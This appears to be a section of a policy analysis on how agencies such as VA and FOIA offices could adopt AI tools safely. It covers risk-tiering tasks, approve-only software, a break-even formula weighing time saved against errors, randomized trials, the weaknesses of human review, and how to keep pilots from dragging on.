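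The cases that simpler tools pass to staff have often waited longest as a result. How much harm a delay would do in these cases depends on whether today's best models can read such files accurately. An agency could find out by testing the models on cases it has already decided.

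## The case for using AI only where errors can be caught and undone

An agency that tested today's models on cases it had already decided would probably find that they did some jobs well and others badly. It could then use them for the jobs they did well and keep people on the rest. VA and the National Archives each do dozens of different jobs, so on this view each should decide job by job whether to use AI, based on whether anyone would notice a mistake and whether the agency could correct it.

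### Sorting FOIA work by risk

Adam Marshall makes a version of this case in a proposal to sort FOIA tasks by how much harm a mistake would do, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in September 2026. He can imagine AI running the whole process, from interpreting a request to answering it, but questions whether that is worth working towards.

AI is fairly good at low-risk tasks such as acknowledging requests, where a mistake might only give someone the wrong date. The decisions at the core of FOIA, about what to search and what to withhold, are high-risk because a mistake can permanently hide a record from the public.

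Marshall would also test whether each tool gets records to people sooner. An automatic acknowledgement could be accurate and still fail this test, because the requester would wait just as long for the records. The main weakness of starting with the safest jobs is that automating them may do little to shorten the wait. If they take up 5% of staff time, automating all of them frees at most 5%, and most of the delay may come from searching and redacting.

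Mistakes in searching are harder to catch than mistakes in redacting, though searching may look safer. A requester can see a blacked-out paragraph and appeal against it, but can't see an email that the search missed. Howard would bar agencies from claiming to have searched effectively if they used AI tools that return inaccurate results. Taken literally, this would hold AI to a higher standard than keyword searching, which also misses many relevant emails. A fairer rule would require an AI tool to find more of the relevant emails than the agency's current method does.

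Some proposals would make mistakes in high-risk tasks easier to catch. *AI Meets FOIA Law* (2026) suggests protocols that let other people retrace an AI search, require every redaction to name the exemption behind it, and have a person review the result. According to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study*, the legal scholar Ronald Capaldi wants audits of the algorithms agencies use for FOIA. An audit could reveal, for example, that a search tool regularly misses scanned documents, a pattern no single requester would see. Capaldi would also stop agencies from using the trade secrets exemption to hide how a contractor's software works.

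### Software that can approve but not refuse

VA's survivors' system can grant claims but leaves every possible refusal to a person. This is called asymmetric design, and Canada's immigration department uses it for visitor records, which let people extend a stay. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the process:

1. Software sorts the applications by how complex they are.
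2. If an application is routine, the software approves the person's eligibility. It sends the others to officers, who still approve most of them.
3. An officer runs security and criminal checks on every applicant, can overturn the software's approval, and makes the final decision.

Some of the software's rules come from machine learning on past files, but people review them before use, and the system can't add rules by itself. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada also approves some other kinds of application without an officer. Its *Question Period Note* says the department's models exist to approve straightforward cases, "never to automatically refuse applicants".

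Applicants can still lose out when the software wrongly treats a routine case as complex, because they wait longer than similar people it approves. This mistake never shows up as a wrong decision. People who were refused or waited months often can't tell whether the software sorted their case, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. The department could measure how often the mistake happens by having officers check a random sample of the complex cases for routine ones.

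Approve-only software works best for all-or-nothing benefits. A VA disability rating is a percentage, so software that gave Cordle 40% when he was due 80% would have cost him $1,400 a month while appearing to approve his claim. VA could avoid this by letting software grant only the highest rating possible for the condition and sending anything lower to a rater.

Wrong approvals also harm people if the agency tries to reverse them. Nieberg (2026) reported in *A VA system paid out millions in ‘improper’ claims* that VA's survivors' system approved one family's claim in two days and paid $22,692, though the link it drew between two medical conditions needed a doctor's opinion. Taking the money back from a family that had told the truth could do more harm than never paying it. An agency that automates approvals should therefore expect to bear most of the cost of its mistakes.

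Asymmetric design could also make incomplete summaries less dangerous. Raters still have to search the file themselves, as VA OIG noted, and that search uses up much of the time a summary saves. VA could instead require a full search only before a refusal or a low rating. If a full search takes 70 minutes and a third of claims need one, the tool would still save an average of 47 minutes a claim.

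Releasing records needs a different design, because an agency can't take back a document once someone has copied it. It can reverse a refusal, but readers seldom know enough to challenge one, so it isn't safe to let software withhold records by itself either. Software could propose releases while people check every borderline case and every passage that might fall under an exemption. The State Department's cable review already works roughly like this, but checking only a sample of the proposed releases would be much harder to defend for files that name informants.

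### A break-even rule

Even well-designed software makes some mistakes, so an agency needs to know how many are too many. Weighing days saved against harm from errors gives a limit. If a tool saves *d* days on an average case, and each error it adds does as much harm as *H* days of waiting, it does more good than harm when

added errors per case < *d* ÷ *H*

Suppose one tool had caused the whole fall of about 60 days in VA's average wait, and each error it added was a wrongful denial that took 600 days to correct. The tool would be worth having if it added fewer than 10 wrongful denials per hundred claims (60 ÷ 600 = 10%). If each error did as much harm as 3,000 days of waiting, the limit would be 2 per hundred.

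The limit also depends on how much of the time saved is really due to the tool:

| Harm of one error | Tool saves 60 days | Tool saves 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| 600 days | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,100 days (about Cordle's wait) | 5.5 points | 1.4 points |
| 3,000 days | 2 points | 0.5 points |

A limit of 10 points may seem far too generous. About 17% of VA's claims already contain a mistake, and few people would accept an error rate of 27% in return for answers two months sooner. If they think a wrongful denial is worse than a 600-day wait, perhaps because the sick person also hears that they don't qualify, then *H* should be higher. The rule is useful mainly because it makes people say how much worse they think an error is than a delay.

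It also shows why it matters whether errors can be caught and undone. Catching errors before the letter goes out means fewer reach claimants, and correcting the rest quickly lowers *H*. If VA used some of the staff time a tool saved to correct wrongful denials in 300 days instead of 600, the limit would double from 10 points to 20, and the people wrongly denied would lose less.

### What the rule leaves out

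The rule uses averages, which can hide harm to a particular group. According to U.S. Medicine, Sterling Thomas of GAO warned Congress that AI follows patterns in large data sets and that veterans' experiences often differ from those patterns. A tool that adds two wrongful denials per hundred claims is well below the 10-point limit, but if those denials all fall on 5% of claimants, it adds 40 per hundred for that group. The agency should apply the rule to each group it can identify as well as to all claimants together.

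Wrongful denials do much more harm on average when some people never appeal. A veteran with 30 years to live who gives up after a wrongful denial goes about 11,000 days without the money. If one in ten wrongly denied veterans gives up and the others wait 600 days, the average time without the money rises to 1,640 days, and the limit falls from 10 points to 3.7. Even that limit is too high, because veterans who give up also never receive back pay.

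Average error rates are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen records marked for release and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the 72,891 cables from 1998 that State's classifier marked for release would include nearly 220 dangerous ones. An agency can't easily rule out such errors by testing, but it can keep the most sensitive files away from the software and limit how many cases the software processes before someone looks at the results.

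Finally, a tool often harms different people from the ones it helps. At the 10-point limit, one veteran waits 600 days longer for every ten who get their money 60 days sooner. Correcting errors quickly reduces this unfairness but doesn't remove it.

### A test that would supply the numbers

VA doesn't know how many days its claims tool saves or how many errors it adds, but a trial could measure both:

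1. **Assign the tool at random.** VA could introduce a new tool office by office in random order and compare offices that have it with offices still waiting for it. Every office would get the tool eventually if it worked. If VA let offices volunteer, the keenest managers would go first, and their offices might have sped up anyway.
2. **Re-review a sample blind.** Experienced raters would decide some claims again from the full file, without knowing the original decision or whether the first rater had used the tool. Two raters should do some of the same claims, to show how often people disagree with each other.
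3. **Track appeals.** For each group, VA would record how many people appeal, how many win and how long they wait. This gives an estimate of *H*. The blind review should include denials that nobody appealed, since those errors would otherwise stay hidden.

VA's national queue complicates the comparison between offices. If an office with the tool finishes early and takes work from one without it, waits fall at both, and the tool's effect looks smaller than it is. Assigning individual claims at random, for example by the last digit of the file number, would separate the groups better. The separation still wouldn't be complete, because raters who spend less time on some claims thanks to the tool might finish the others sooner.

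The reviewers should include people who learned the job before the tool arrived. Reviewers who rely on its summaries may look only for the kinds of evidence it lists, and so miss what it misses.

The size of the trial depends on the limit. If about 17% of claims contain a mistake, VA would need to re-review roughly 270 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point increase. Detecting a 2-point increase would take about 5,800 in each group, or 11,600 altogether. VA completes that many claims in under a day and a half. If each second review took two hours, the trial would need about 12 people for a year, a small expense compared with a $485 million contract. Checking small groups separately would require more reviews.

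### When checking becomes a formality

People who favour caution object that this approach relies too much on the person checking the AI's output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world, 20 of which restrict decisions made solely by a machine. Green concluded from research on how people work with algorithms that people can't reliably do the checking these policies expect. A required human check can then make a bad tool look safe and let the agency and the supplier blame a junior official when it fails.

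The false fraud findings that Michigan's staff approved fit this account. People also make mistakes by overruling software. VA staff can override the rules-based program that helps rate disabilities, and FedScoop reported that an inspector general's review found nearly 10,000 of their overrides between April and September 2024 were unwarranted or not properly justified. The review identified only a small cost, just over $67,000 from a dozen overrides, and a badly explained override may still be right. But giving staff the power to overrule software doesn't ensure that they use it well.

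A heavy workload makes careful checking harder. According to Nieberg, Scott Hope of Disabled American Veterans expects some complacency in anyone who relies too much on automation, and pointed out that software might handle 2,000 cases a day while a person can do 100. Checking every case would take 20 people. One person could check a random 5% instead, which would reveal a faulty rule fairly quickly but miss most individual mistakes.

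Green's evidence is more worrying for risk scores than for summaries that cite their sources. Many of the tools Green discusses give risk scores, such as those judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant, and no document shows whether a score is right. With a summary, a rater can open the cited page and check whether the blood pressure reading is there. But the rater is much less likely to catch evidence the summary left out, which is a reason to require a full search before a denial.

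A check also takes time, so it can do more harm than good. Suppose a tool adds five wrongful denials per hundred claims, each as bad as 600 days of waiting. A reviewer who catches half of them prevents harm equal to an average of 15 days of waiting per claim, so the check is worthwhile if it delays each claim by less than that. If the reviewer mostly clicks "approve" and catches only a tenth, the limit falls to three days. An agency could measure how many errors reviewers catch by occasionally giving them cases with known mistakes, and removing those cases before any letters went out.

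Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, they show that it suits the job and that the proposed human check works. The public would then review the agency's written case, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm until it was approved. This would have exposed weak checks like Michigan's. But agencies would have to justify only the algorithms they adopted, and people already waiting for decisions would keep waiting during the approval process.

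### When a pilot never ends

Supporters of adoption have the opposite worry, that testing gives a nervous agency a respectable way to do nothing. A manager can always ask for one more pilot, and most people will see that as prudent. If the tool works, the delay is harmful. For example, if VA withheld a tool that saves 60 days per claim from half its claims for a year, veterans would wait 90 million days longer in total.

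A trial doesn't have to lose that many days. VA would need to begin with a small group using the tool, so that a bad tool harmed few people. Once early results looked safe, VA could extend the tool to most claims and withhold it from only 5,800. The comparison group would then lose about 350,000 days, less than half a percent of the earlier figure. The blind review could give results within months. Appeals take longer, but VA could use past appeals to estimate *H* in the meantime.

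Agencies can finish a pilot even when they decide against the tool. The US National Center for Health Statistics tested software for finding confidential personal data in records, and a spokesperson said in August 2023 that it hadn't met the office's needs in an efficient and timely way, according to Information Today. The centre made a decision and explained it, which VA has not done for its paused rating tool.

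To prevent endless pilots, an agency could publish an end date and a limit on added errors before the trial starts. It would also have to say what happens if the date passes without a decision. Adopting the tool automatically would reward a team for running a poor test, but dropping it automatically would let anyone who opposed it win by stalling. The agency could set the default by task, keeping a tool that removes duplicate files but switching off one that helps refuse claims or withhold records.
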